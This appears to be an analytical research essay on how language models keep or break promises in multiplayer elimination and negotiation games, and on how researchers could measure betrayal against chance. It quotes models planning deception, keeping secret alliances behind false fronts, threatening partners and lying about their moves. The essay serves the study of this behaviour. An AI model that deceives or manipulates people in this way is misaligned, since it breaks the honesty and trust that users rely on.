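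Many friendly statements don't meet the definition. In Mazur's Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told a partner, "Our alliance is unbreakable", and said in the same message that it was "locked in on voting P4 out". Only the second statement mentions a vote.

### Promises that are hard to score

A promise with an exception can be hard to score. Suppose PXBB's pact with QSZX, like some of its other pacts, was to lapse if the partner became disruptive. A researcher who ignores the exception will count PXBB's vote against QSZX as a betrayal, even if QSZX had become disruptive. But a researcher who accepts PXBB's own judgment of whether QSZX was disruptive could never catch PXBB breaking its word, because PXBB could decide to vote against a partner first and judge it disruptive afterwards.

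It would be fairer to show the messages from before the vote to several judges who don't know how PXBB voted, and ask whether QSZX had met the condition. If QSZX had, the promise no longer applied, and the researcher should leave it out of the count instead of recording it as kept. The exception should apply only if PXBB had told QSZX about it beforehand.

Promises to rivals can conflict. A player who tells P2 it will vote against P5, and tells P5 it will vote against P2, must break at least one promise because it has only one ballot. Promises that look compatible can also conflict. If a player promises each of its six rivals not to vote against them, it must break one promise and will keep the other five. Its kept rate is 83%, which looks high even though a broken promise was certain. Researchers should therefore also report the share of ballots that break at least one promise.

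Some pacts have no clear end. By the third round, FDDZ was already unsure about its understanding with PXBB, who voted against FDDZ in the fourth. PXBB may have betrayed FDDZ if a promise without an end date lasts until somebody withdraws it, but not if it covers only the next vote. The messages can't show which rule applies when the players themselves are unsure, so a careful analyst would count broken promises under both.

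A player may also abandon a plan that has lost support. Suppose it promises a partner to vote against P4, finds that everyone else is turning against P2, and votes against P2 as well. Unless the partner agreed to the switch before the vote, the player has broken its promise, although the partner may be no worse off and might have wanted the switch. The Elimination Game lets players discuss such a change in a last private message of up to 30 words just before the vote. In Agent Island, a player who changes its plan after hearing the speeches cannot tell its partner privately.

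### Kept promises in Survivor and Dead Last

The best figures on promise-keeping come from He and colleagues, who compared what players said in their two elimination games with how they voted next. They counted a call for a joint vote as kept if the caller then voted against the named player, and a declaration of alliance as kept if the speaker did not vote against the ally on the next ballot. Callers followed their own calls 83% of the time, compared with 25% for random voting.

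| Model | Declarations checked | Ally spared at the next vote | Vote calls checked | Caller voted for the named target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 322 | 98% | 319 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 83% | 93 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 90% | 170 | 81% |
| Gemma3-27B | 75 | 92% | 257 | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 91% | 106 | 88% |
| Gemma3-12B | 74 | 91% | 170 | 88% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 79% | 137 | 59% |
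| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 85% | 289 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46 | 83% | 175 | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 83% | 182 | 82% |
| Random voting | – | 73% | – | 25% |

The figures for allies look high partly because a random vote would usually spare any given player. With six players left, a random ballot spares a given ally 80% of the time, and with four left, 67% of the time. The rate of broken declarations is easier to interpret. Across all models, speakers voted against a declared ally about 8% of the time, compared with 27% for random voters. GPT-5-mini made 40% of the declarations and almost never broke one, while the other nine models together broke about 13% of theirs.

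Several of the percentages are based on very few checks. Qwen3-1.7B spared an ally in 15 of 18 checks (83%), and the 95% confidence interval for that rate, about 61% to 94%, includes the 73% expected by chance. The intervals for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B also include 73%, so for half of the models the data do not establish that they spare allies more often than random voters would. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every check as independent, while several may come from the same game.

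All ten models followed their own calls to vote a player out far more often than chance would predict. These calls are a weak test of honesty, though, because a player who urges others to vote out P4 normally wants P4 gone and loses nothing by voting against P4. The high rates show that the models' ballots usually match their speeches, but not that a model would keep a promise that had become inconvenient.

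He and colleagues also found that weak models broke their calls by voting for players nobody had named, while strong models switched to another player's call when their own lost support. A strong model's broken call may therefore be good play, while a weak model may have failed to connect its vote with what it had just said. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the lowest-rated in these two games, followed 82% of its calls, far more than the larger Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B.

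Labelling errors are unlikely to explain these results, since all three labelling methods ranked the speakers in nearly the same order. The researchers checked a set of labels by hand, probably harder cases than most, and rejected 15% of them. If 15% of all the vote calls were mislabelled, and the speakers' ballots matched those false calls only by chance, the speakers would have followed about 93% of their real calls, so the errors would make the models look less consistent than they are.

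The rule for declarations may overstate promise-keeping more, because it tests only the next vote. A player who declared an alliance in the first round, spared its ally, and voted against it in the second would count as having kept its word.

Everyone in the game appears to have heard these statements. In the engine that He and colleagues describe, a player's message can go to everyone, to its secret team, or to nobody else. Neither Survivor nor Dead Last has teams, so two players could not make a deal in private. If a player promised its vote to two rivals, both heard both promises, and anyone who declared an alliance also warned the other players about it. The rates at which players kept their promises in these games may not apply to Agent Island and the Elimination Game, where players can make private deals and say different things to different people.

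### Votes against private partners

Mazur's Elimination Game reports a "buddy betrayal" rate, which measures how often a model votes against a player it has talked with privately. One chart shows the rate for each model as the betrayer, and another shows it for each model as the victim. The rate is easy to calculate for thousands of ballots because it doesn't require interpreting messages, but it can include votes that broke no promise.

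Some players threatened their conversation partners. Gemini 2.0 Flash told P8, "Vote P6 or I vote you." Mistral Large 2 told P7, "Let's align our votes with P6 to eliminate you instead", and apologized. If these messages were private, a vote against P7, or against P8 after it refused, would raise the buddy betrayal rate without breaking a promise. The same is true if two players talk, agree on nothing, and then vote against each other.

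The rate can also miss broken promises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told one partner that they needed to vote for P2 that night and get P3 to join them. If Claude had then voted against P3, it would have abandoned its own plan, but the vote would count as a buddy betrayal only if Claude had also talked privately with P3. The two measures nearly coincide only when three players are left, because a player who has promised a partner to vote out the third player can break that promise only by voting against the partner.

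The chance rate, which is how often a random voter would vote against a private partner, rises as players leave. If each player has one partner in a round, the rate is 14% with eight players left, 33% with four, and 50% with three. A model eliminated in the first round votes only once, at a chance rate of 14%, while a finalist votes six times, at an average chance rate of 27%. Models that last longer can therefore have a higher buddy betrayal rate even if every model votes at random. This effect is stronger if partners from earlier rounds also count, because a player who has talked with both of the last two rivals must vote against a partner.

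The players also influence who their partners are by ranking the others before each set of private chats. A model might rarely vote against its partners because it asks to talk with players it already favours. Another might seek out a dangerous rival to learn its plans, then vote against it as it had already planned to, and appear disloyal. A researcher would need to assign some partners at random to find out whether a conversation changed the vote.

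Mazur's summaries of why models voted against their partners mostly describe the partner as a threat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasons include the partner's alliances, influence over votes and chance of winning the final. MiniMax-Text-01's reasons include a suspicion that the partner was already working against it. A model that votes against a partner for that reason may be retaliating, so researchers should record which player broke the agreement first. Like Mazur's other summaries, these describe models from early 2025 and give no counts.

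### Deception, changes of mind and mistakes

The ballot alone doesn't show whether a player who broke a promise planned to all along, changed its mind, or made a mistake. Messages to third players are the most useful evidence because they can reveal a plan before the player carries it out.

DeepSeek R1 once told an ally that they should "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". It had evidently decided to turn on P6 while relying on P6's trust. This is good evidence of planned deception, but confirming a planned betrayal would also require knowing what DeepSeek had promised P6 and how it later voted. Qwen QwQ-32B proposed pretending to focus on P3 while secretly coordinating against P8.

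*A Game of Bots* describes another case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret and put up a false front to influence someone's vote. Misleading an outsider is deceptive, but it doesn't necessarily break a promise. The post's messages were chosen for being frightening, so, like Mazur's quotations, they don't show how often models plan such deception.

In another message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that P8 had been its closest ally all game but was now too strong to face in the final rounds. This looks like a change of mind, since those rounds had only just come near. Llama 3.3 70B similarly explained a vote against P2 by writing that their alliance had "run its course". But either model could have planned from the start to drop its ally at that point, because a reason written at the time of the vote cannot show when the player decided.

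A player can also change its mind honestly and then deceive its ally about the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that telling P4 about its shift away from their alliance might backfire, because P4 could feel betrayed. Claude may have meant its original promise, but if it kept reassuring P4 after deciding to leave, those later messages were dishonest.

Models also lose track of the game. Several of the quoted messages correct a partner who wanted to target a player already out, and DeepSeek R1 corrected itself after noticing that P2 had left in the previous round. GPT-4.5 Preview reminded P7 that it was P6, P7's own partner. A confused player could vote against an ally by mistake, or forget whom it had promised to vote against. Some of Mazur's games included versions of the models that kept notes. If these versions broke fewer promises than the ordinary ones, forgetting would probably explain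 part of the difference, although notes would also help a player plan a betrayal.

Results from Werewolf suggest roughly how many votes against allies could be mistakes. Two werewolves know each other's identity and share a score, so neither normally gains by voting the other out. In the games that He and colleagues ran, GPT-5-mini never voted against its living partner, but Gemma3-4B did so in 23% of its votes as a werewolf and Qwen3-1.7B in 36%. Random voting would produce at most about 25%, because at least five players remain whenever both werewolves are alive to vote. A werewolf might occasionally vote against its partner to look innocent, but the simplest explanation for rates this high is that these small models often fail to act on who their allies are. Gemma3-4B also spared its declared allies least often in the elimination games, possibly without planning to betray them.

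Researchers could separate these explanations more reliably by asking players about their intentions during the game. Mirakhor (2026) built AmongUs-X, a test based on the secret-impostor game Among Us, to find out whether models really deceive or win by other means. It covers more than 8,700 games with 21 families of models. Mirakhor asks the players what they believe at fixed points during each meeting, so their answers can be compared with what they tell the others.

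A researcher could privately ask each player whom it expects to vote against, once just after it promises not to vote against a partner and again just before the vote. A player that names its partner the first time probably never meant the promise. A player that names its partner only the second time has changed its mind. If a player names someone else both times and then votes against its partner, a mistake is more likely. The researcher should ask these questions in a copy of the game, since asking a player about betrayal might give it the idea.

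### So Long Sucker

John Nash and others designed the four-player game So Long Sucker in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win. They move coloured chips instead of voting, and their promises are about moves everyone can see, such as giving a chip to someone who has run out, so everyone can tell whether a player kept its promise. Ballots in Agent Island are secret, so a player there can deny having voted a certain way.

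In a January 2026 experiment, four models played 162 games of So Long Sucker, and the experimenters recorded 4,768 messages. GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of games in the simplest version, where each player had three chips, but only 10% when each had seven. Gemini 3 Flash's win rate rose from 9% to 90%. The experimenters concluded that simple tests underestimate how well models can deceive.

These win rates do not measure broken promises. A longer game gives a player more chances to deceive, but it also requires more planning and a better memory of the board. One person who played against the models complained that they repeated themselves and kept mentioning a first move long after it was made. Gemini could have won the longer games by deceiving its rivals, by understanding the position better, or both. The experimenters would need to compare each promised move with the move the player made to distinguish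 these explanations.

### Promises between people on television

Some television games test promises much more strictly than a call to vote together does. In the British show Golden Balls, four contestants vote out two, and the remaining two each secretly choose to split or steal the prize money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing therefore never pays less than splitting, whatever the other player does, so a contestant who promises to split has no financial reason to keep the promise.

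In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler found that slightly more than half of the finalists chose to split the prize, although the prizes averaged over $20,000. Finalists who promised to split were more likely to do so. Finalists were less likely to split with someone who had earlier tried to vote them out. Contestants on *The Weakest Link* similarly tended to vote against people who had voted against them.

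Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and Cooperation*, studied a similar choice on a Dutch show and distinguished promises that contestants volunteered from promises that the presenter prompted. Contestants who volunteered a promise were much more likely to share the money, but prompted promises were of little use for predicting what a contestant would do. Contestants who already intended to share may have been more willing to promise it, so this does not prove that promising made people more honest.

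The difference matters for language models because the rules of Agent Island and the Elimination Game put players in private conversations every round, and nearly all players offer some kind of cooperation. These offers may be closer to the promises that the presenter prompted. A model that volunteers a specific promise, naming the round and the ballot, might be more reliable than one that only returns a partner's friendly words. Researchers could test this with the game logs.

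People also bring expectations from outside the game. A chapter on the American show *Survivor* says that during the second season the *Los Angeles Times* warned parents about the show's talk of backstabbing, but that critics now seldom focus on the betrayals. Contestants who have watched earlier seasons know that an ally may vote them out, and may treat a promise as binding only while it suits both sides. Models have presumably read a great deal about *Survivor*, so when they make alliances they may be imitating players who expected to break them.

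## What happens to voting blocs near the end

Even if all its members keep their promises to each other, a voting bloc may have to vote out one of its own. If a bloc of *k* players removes everybody else and the game ends with *f* finalists, the bloc must then remove *k* − *f* of its members. In Agent Island, two players reach the final, so a pair never has to split, but a trio must drop one member and a bloc of four must drop two. In He and colleagues' version of Survivor, three players reach the final, so a trio can stay together.

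Players anticipate that a bloc will turn on its own members once the outsiders are gone. In Mazur's Elimination Game, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet warned P4, who belonged to a trio, that "someone becomes expendable once I'm gone". The warning was self-serving but correct. When a trio and one outsider remain, the member the other two would drop next has a reason to join the outsider in voting against one of them, although this would only produce a 2–2 tie.

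Allies also turn into rivals for the final. An ally who is good at winning people over protects its partners in the early rounds but may beat them once three players are left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered to turn on P7 because the eliminated players might prefer P7 in a final between the two of them, and DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to remove P2 because of P2's "jury appeal".

Loyalty also becomes less useful as the game goes on. A player who spares an ally in the second round may get that ally's support in several later votes. At the last elimination vote, the ally has no later round in which to return the favour, though an ally who is voted out can still punish the player when the jury votes.

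### Does a known end undo a bloc from the start?

Game theorists have a standard argument that cooperation should break down when players know which round is the last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) sets it out for a donation game, in which one player at a time may give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. A selfish player gives nothing in the last round, because no later round remains in which it could be rewarded. Since everyone will refuse in the last round whatever happened earlier, giving in the second-to-last round brings no reward either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so selfish players never give at all.

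The proof assumes that a player's current choice does not affect what the player earns later. That assumption fails in an elimination game, where each vote can change who is still playing. In the four-player example, C and D could stay together until the final because each preferred the other as an opponent. Knowing when the game will end mainly threatens blocs whose members would rather face someone else in the final.

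*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) reaches a different answer even for a standard repeated game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets *T*, the highest payoff. The players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. In this version, a player cannot save its disloyalty for the last round, because a player who becomes less loyal in one round becomes less loyal in all of them. Over *H* rounds, full cooperation is then stable exactly when

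(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*)

If a player gets 5 for betraying a cooperator (*T*), 3 for mutual cooperation (*R*) and 1 for mutual betrayal (*P*), cooperation holds in games of three or more rounds but fails in games of two. So a player who decides each round separately should drop an ally at the last opportunity, while one who follows a single rule for the whole game may stay loyal to the end.

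### How often a random ballot hits an ally

Votes against allies become more common late in the game even if nobody's attitude changes. If *n* players are left and a voter has *a* allies among the other *n* − 1, a random ballot names an ally with probability *a*/(*n* − 1).

| Players left | One ally | Two allies | Three allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| 7 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
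| 5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | – |

When all three survivors are allies, every vote must be against an ally. A vote like this shows which ally the voter would rather lose, but not whether the voter is loyal.

Real players favour their allies, so their betrayal rates start below these figures, but the rates rise for the same reason. Suppose a player is always a quarter as likely to vote against a given ally as against a given outsider. If it has one ally, it votes against that ally 4% of the time with eight players left, 11% with four and 20% with three. Its betrayal rate rises fivefold even though it is as loyal at the end as at the beginning.

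Researchers can remove this effect by estimating how willing players are to name an ally compared with an outsider. If *w* is that relative willingness and *o* is the number of outsiders, then

chance of naming an ally = *wa* ÷ (*wa* + *o*)

*w* = (ballots against allies ÷ ballots against outsiders) × (*o* ÷ *a*)

The player in the example has a *w* of 0.25 throughout. If *w* rises towards the end, players are turning on their allies, and if it passes 1, they are targeting allies more than outsiders. A late betrayal rate above the chance rate is therefore strong evidence of a strategic turn. A late rate below chance can also be evidence of one if earlier rates were even further below chance. Researchers should leave out ballots cast when no outsiders are left, because *w* can't be estimated from them.

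The age of a broken alliance can be misleading in a similar way. An alliance that breaks in round two can be at most one round old, while one that breaks in round five may be four rounds old. Late betrayals will therefore tend to involve older alliances even if an alliance's age doesn't affect whether it breaks.

Winners all survive to the last vote, so for the same reason they would have betrayed more allies than early losers even if betrayal did not help them win.

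### The published Agent Island game

In the game that Murphy excerpts, a bloc formed slowly and eventually had no outsiders left. In the first round, ZJLW and XTFR made their no-vote pact and both voted against WGWF, who was eliminated. PXBB was not yet working with them and, by its own account, cast the only vote against FDDZ.

In the second round, XTFR and PXBB voted against QSZX, while ZJLW voted against HQKM. If the players' accounts are right, QSZX and HQKM tied at three votes each, and a random draw eliminated HQKM. If ZJLW had voted with its partner XTFR, QSZX would have been eliminated by four votes to two. At this point, XTFR and ZJLW's pact kept them from voting against each other but did not make them vote together.

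XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW first voted together in the third round, when they removed QSZX. In the fourth, XTFR and PXBB voted against FDDZ, the last player outside the trio, who was eliminated. Only the three allies remained for the last elimination vote, so each had to vote against another. XTFR and PXBB both named ZJLW. If they had each chosen at random between their two allies, both would have named ZJLW a quarter of the time.

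XTFR told the jury that it cast this vote on principle. It said it had strong ties with ZJLW but found ZJLW's last pitch "slightly less operational" than PXBB's, and called its decision "rule-first, not loyalty-first". But XTFR had renewed no-vote pacts with both players in the third round. If both pacts still applied, it had to break one, and it could have described either choice as putting principle above loyalty.

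XTFR had also voted with PXBB in each of the previous three rounds, so loyalty to PXBB explains its last vote as well as the stated rule does. Its pacts made an exception for evasive or disruptive behaviour, but a slightly weaker pitch is hardly either. XTFR therefore probably broke its promise to ZJLW, if that promise was still in force. PXBB may have broken one too, because ZJLW's third-round speech seems to refer to a no-vote pact with PXBB as well, which the players called a "guardrail".

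This game shows that a model can make a pact in the first round, vote against the same partner in the last, and give the jury a respectable reason. We can't tell from it how often that happens, whether XTFR had planned it, or whether XTFR was trying to pick the weaker opponent. PXBB beat XTFR in the final, so if XTFR did want the weaker opponent, it either misjudged PXBB or would have lost to ZJLW as well.

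The other first-round pact, between QSZX and FDDZ, lasted until QSZX left. It would count as a success in a tally of broken promises, although neither player ever had to choose between the other and a place in the final.

### Turning on a partner while an outsider remains

Votes cast while outsiders remain are more informative. Several debates on the website Opper apparently belong to a single game, because each new prompt listed the earlier votes. In the prompt, Opper described the game as a Survivor-style elimination, let the models send each other secret messages, and promised the winner $1 million for charity. The models knew one another's names.

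| Round | Player who left | Voted against that player | Other ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok | GPT, Gemini, Claude, Kimi, Sonar | Grok named Claude |
| 2 | Gemini | Claude, GPT, Kimi | Sonar and Gemini named GPT |
| 3 | GPT | Claude, Kimi, Sonar | GPT named Sonar |
| 4 | Claude | Kimi, Sonar | – |

By the third round, Claude, GPT and Kimi had voted together twice. They could have removed Sonar, the only player outside the group, but Claude and Kimi voted out GPT instead. In Opper's record of that round, Kimi changed its vote after reading Claude's argument. Kimi called GPT the biggest "jury threat", reasoned that voting against Sonar could lead to a two–two tie, and acknowledged that it was breaking the alliance. In the opening round, one model in Opper's debate had called a vote against GPT premature but added that removing the strongest player could make sense later.

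Kimi's vote looks strategic because its stated reason concerned the final and the likely vote count. The ballots alone would not show a strategic turn. Two of the group's three members voted against a partner, which is the average that random voting would produce, since each could choose from two partners and one outsider.

In the next round, Sonar voted against Claude, its partner from the round before, partly on the mistaken claim that Claude had received three votes in the first round and one in the third. The record in the prompt shows that Claude had received only one vote all game, in the first round, which was the same total as Sonar's. A researcher who saw only that Sonar had voted out a recent partner just before the final might mistake this error for careful planning.

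In Opper's *Who do you vote for to win this survivor style elimination*, Kimi won the jury's unanimous support after helping to vote out two models it had worked with. That is one case of a player benefiting from betrayal, but Sonar, the losing finalist, had also just voted out a partner, so either possible winner had turned on a partner. The same was true in Murphy's game, where XTFR and PXBB had both voted against ZJLW.

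### What the published counts leave out

No published figure for these games corrects for the chance of voting against an ally, which rises from round to round. Mazur's charts of votes against private partners do not separate the votes by round or by the age of the alliance, and none shows whether the betrayer went on to win. The replay tool in sanand0's *Elimination Game* shows active alliances and votes for each round and gives examples of twelve kinds of "scary" behaviour, but it does not count betrayals.

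He and colleagues come closest, because they compare the share of allies that models spared with a chance rate of 73%. But that rate is pooled across all rounds, and a random vote is more likely to hit an ally as players leave. If models broke 5% of their declarations with six players left and about 10% with four, they would be no less loyal at the end, relative to chance.

The figures also combine two games with different endings. An ally who reaches the last three in Survivor is a rival for the jury's votes, whereas the survivors in Dead Last have to agree on a split, so a reliable ally is worth keeping. Dead Last supplied 150 of the 240 games. If models dropped strong allies late in Survivor but protected them in Dead Last, the combined rate might barely change.

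The Agent Island logs would allow a better count. The 999 games should contain 2,997 ballots from the last elimination vote, apart from any the engine could not read. The useful ballots are from players who had to choose between one ally and one outsider. Researchers could compare these players' *w* with that of players earlier in the game, then check whether those who voted against the ally won more often than those who did not. But players who turn on an ally may differ in other ways, such as already having the outsider's support.

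A game without eliminations would avoid the problem of disappearing outsiders. In Mazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, three models talk and then secretly choose to move one, three or five steps. Players who choose the same number do not move, and the first to reach the finish wins. Mazur writes that large models charm the others and then "knife their partners late". In one match, with all three players on 18 steps, each swore to choose three but chose five.

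All three players stay in until the end, so a late rise in broken promises could not come from having fewer targets. Mazur's remark is based on thousands of matches, but it is an impression, not a round-by-round count. The temptation to lie also grows near the finish, because a single successful lie can then win the race. Late lies would show that models respond to an approaching end, but not necessarily that they planned for it.

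### How people and models behave when they know the end

When people know how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last, they cooperate a great deal at first and much less near the end, contrary to the standard theory of finitely repeated games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) for this pattern. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that 10 to 20% of people typically still cooperate in the final round. Most people evidently respond to the end when it is close, without reasoning backward from it all the way to the first round.

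Human players of Survivor can also run out of outsiders. In the first American season, the four allies who had voted out Gretchen Cordy became the last four contestants, so they had only each other to vote against. Kelly Wiglesworth later had to vote out an ally, but she could choose which one, and she eliminated Rudy Boesch instead of Richard Hatch. As with XTFR's last ballot, only the choice between allies needs explaining.

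Affonso tested 25 language models on ten-round games in which the prompt gave the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than 54% through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time in round one and still did so 57% of the time in the last round, far more than people do. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

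Gemini's sudden drop in cooperation most closely resembles a player turning on an ally at the last opportunity. This requires only one step of backward induction, since a player who applied the full argument would defect from the start. Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" in the earlier rounds to "strategic" and "defect" in the last. The slower decline in Claude's cooperation is harder to interpret, because some of it may be a response to opponents who had already defected. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not apply backward induction to these choices.

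Smaller models seem to respond to whether a game has a fixed end, but not to how close that end is. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but none of the models tested worked backward from the last round. This matters for He and colleagues' results because seven of their ten models had 32 billion parameters or fewer.

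Models from different developers also differ in how much attention they pay to the end of the game. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* describes tests in which OpenAI's models paid less attention to the length of the game as the end became more likely.

A test of backward reasoning works only if the players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models cooperated in roughly 90 to 95% of their choices through all 15 rounds. The researchers first treated this as a departure from backward induction, then corrected themselves because the prompt never gave the game's length. Elimination games suit such a test better because players who know how many finalists there will be can work out how many votes remain.

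The comparison with repeated games is limited, however, because a member of a trio at the last vote in Agent Island must name one of its two allies, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma can always cooperate. Affonso's results are therefore most relevant to players who still have an outsider to vote against. If the same habits carry over, Gemini models should be more willing than Claude models to drop an ally when an outsider is still available, and the Agent Island logs include enough games with both families to check this.

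### Do models reason backward?

Running out of outsiders is enough to explain why XTFR voted against an ally in the last round. It does not explain why Kimi gave up GPT while Sonar was still available, or why models in the Elimination Game proposed removing partners who might win over the jury. The messages proposing these removals contain arguments a player reasoning backward from the end of the game would make. But Mazur chose the messages for entertainment, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its vote.

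Imitation of the show is harder to rule out, because models may have learned from it to break up an alliance near the end over a "jury threat". Kimi and PXBB both used that phrase. The prompt in the Opper game named the show, and Sonar appealed to "Survivor dynamics" while getting the votes wrong. But Kimi was not only imitating the show, because its point about a two–two tie applied to the players and ballots in its game. A model could also have learned the habit from the show and then calculated whether it applied.

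To separate these explanations, researchers could save a game with four players left, when a voter can vote out either a strong ally or an outsider, and run the vote under two sets of rules. In one, the jury chooses the winner as usual. In the other, the players know that a coin toss between the two finalists will decide. An ally's popularity with the jury doesn't affect who wins the coin toss, so a model that reasons backward should lose its reason for removing a popular ally. A model that is imitating the show would probably keep voting out "jury threats". If the models vote against the ally about as often as chance predicts under both sets of rules, neither explanation is needed.

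## How the jury changes who is dangerous

To win a game with a jury, a player must reach the final and then win it:

chance of winning the game = chance of reaching the final × chance of winning there

A rival can lower a voter's chance of reaching the final or its chance of winning there. A survival threat is a rival who can get the voter eliminated, for example by leading a bloc. A jury threat is a rival whom the jurors would probably prefer to the voter. One player can be both, but the conduct that gives a player power over eliminations may reduce its support in the final. Murphy built this tension into Agent Island.

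### A leader worth keeping

Suppose four players are left. R has organised most of the eliminations and broken several promises. Q has organised nothing, and everybody likes Q. V has the deciding vote between R and Q. The fourth player is weak enough that, if V survives the next vote, V will face whichever of R and Q remains.

Five jurors will choose the winner. Each independently has a 60% chance of preferring V to R and a 60% chance of preferring Q to V. V needs at least three votes, so V has a 68% chance of beating R in the final and a 32% chance of beating Q. But suppose R is more dangerous before the final, and V has a 60% chance of surviving the next vote if R is still in the game and a 90% chance if Q is there instead.

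| V votes out | V survives the next vote | V then wins the final | V wins the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 90% | 32% | 29% |
| Q | 60% | 68% | 41% |

V should vote out Q, although R looks like the leader and is more likely to get V eliminated. V should remove R only if R's presence would cut V's chance of surviving the next vote to below about 42%. R may even shield V for a while.

With V, R and Q left, only the final matters. V still wants Q gone, and so does R. If each juror would choose Q over R with probability 70%, R has a 16% chance of beating Q in the final and a 32% chance of beating V. R and V therefore both vote Q out, even though Q has made no enemies.

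Some players in the Elimination Game draw the same distinction in their messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash warned P7 that it would lose to P6 in the final vote, and offered itself as P7's "only path to victory". A player in danger has a reason to describe another player as unbeatable, so P7 would have needed its own estimate of how the jury would vote.

### What jurors in the Elimination Game objected to

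Mazur publishes summaries of why juries rejected four finalists. Jurors found Llama 3.3 70B self-serving and cutthroat, and Amazon Nova Pro manipulative. They thought Mistral Large 2 had put short-term gains ahead of trust, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku lacked transparency and was somewhat opportunistic. According to the summaries, jurors also saw some strategic skill in all four. They said they preferred finalists who had shown integrity, fairness and collaboration.

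These reasons suggest that R would struggle in front of a jury of language models, but the summaries cover only losing finalists, and the winners may have broken just as many promises. The voting rule may also affect the reasons jurors give. Jurors in this game vote for the finalist who should lose, which encourages them to list faults, whereas jurors in Agent Island vote for a winner and might list merits instead.

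The finalists also supply much of this vocabulary. DeepSeek R1 told a jury that P6 had put self-interest ahead of loyalty, and Grok 2 asked jurors to "choose integrity over manipulation". As finalists, o3-mini, MiniMax-Text-01 and Microsoft Phi-4 made similar accusations. A juror who repeats one of these phrases may have been persuaded by it, or voted for another reason and borrowed the wording.

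Other finalists made nearly the opposite appeal. Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Pro called their opponents passive and asked for the votes of jurors who wanted to reward active play. DeepSeek R1 used both approaches, accusing one opponent of breaking bonds and another of playing reactively. Researchers could use the logs to check whether finalists who claim integrity beat those who claim control of the game, but claiming integrity can't explain who wins if almost everyone does it.

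Players bargain over what the jury will be told, so they evidently expect it to matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash offered to vote against P8 if P1 told the jury that Gemini was the "mastermind" behind P4's elimination. Gemini seems to have thought that jurors would reward a successful scheme, though the four summaries suggest otherwise. In another game, DeepSeek R1 planned with a partner to present their alliance to the jury as both strategic and loyal.

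### Punishing the betrayal or the account of it

A juror can punish a betrayal only if it knows the betrayal happened. Because ballots are secret in both games, the final speeches may be the juror's best evidence. A juror that complains of disloyalty could resent being betrayed itself, disapprove of something done to another player, or be reacting to how a finalist described its own conduct.

In Murphy's sample game, both finalists had turned on the same ally, so we can't use the result to tell these explanations apart. The other jurors provide little more evidence, because the finalists voted differently only in the first round, when XTFR voted against WGWF and PXBB voted against FDDZ. A study of grudges would need many games to find enough jurors whom only one finalist had betrayed.

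For each of those jurors, a researcher would need to know whether the finalist broke a promise to it, whether the juror knew, and what the speeches said about it. Checking declarations against later ballots, as He and colleagues did, could show whether the finalist broke a promise. The record would be fuller for GPT-5-mini, which made a declaration in 70% of its speeches, than for GPT-4o, which made one in 23%. To find out what a juror knew, the researcher could ask it privately, before the final speeches, who it thought had voted against it.

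All the jurors in a game hear the same speeches, so if the betrayed juror opposes the finalist more often than the other jurors do, the speech alone can't explain the difference. If all the jurors oppose the finalist equally often, they may be reacting to the speech or to a reputation they all know about.

An experiment could separate those two. The researcher would stop a game before the final speeches and write versions of one finalist's speech that admit the broken promise, justify it as a matter of principle, as XTFR did, or leave it out. The jurors would vote after each version, then vote again with their memories edited so that the finalist had kept its promise. Jurors who punish the betrayal itself should be harsher when they remember it, whichever speech they hear. Jurors who respond mainly to the account should change their votes with the speech, even when their memories stay the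 same.

### Jurors who share a developer with a finalist

Things other than a finalist's conduct also affect the jury. Murphy tested whether jurors favour finalists made by their own developer. The test used only finals between models from two different developers, so any juror that shared a developer with one finalist had to choose between that finalist and one from another developer.

Every pairing of a juror and a finalist counts as one observation, scored 1 if the juror voted for that finalist and 0 if not. Murphy then fitted this regression by ordinary least squares:

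chance that juror *i* votes for finalist *j* = baseline for *j*'s developer + *β* if *i* and *j* share a developer

The baseline accounts for some developers' finalists being more popular with everyone. Across 3,601 observations, *β* was 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. Observations from the same game are not independent, because a vote for one finalist is a vote withheld from the other and the jurors have all seen the same contest. Murphy therefore clusters the standard errors by game.

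A second regression estimated the effect separately for each developer, grouping together developers with fewer than 50 same-developer observations. The baselines in the table come from the first regression.

| Finalist's developer | Support from jurors of other developers | Extra support from its own developer's jurors (points) | 95% interval (points) |
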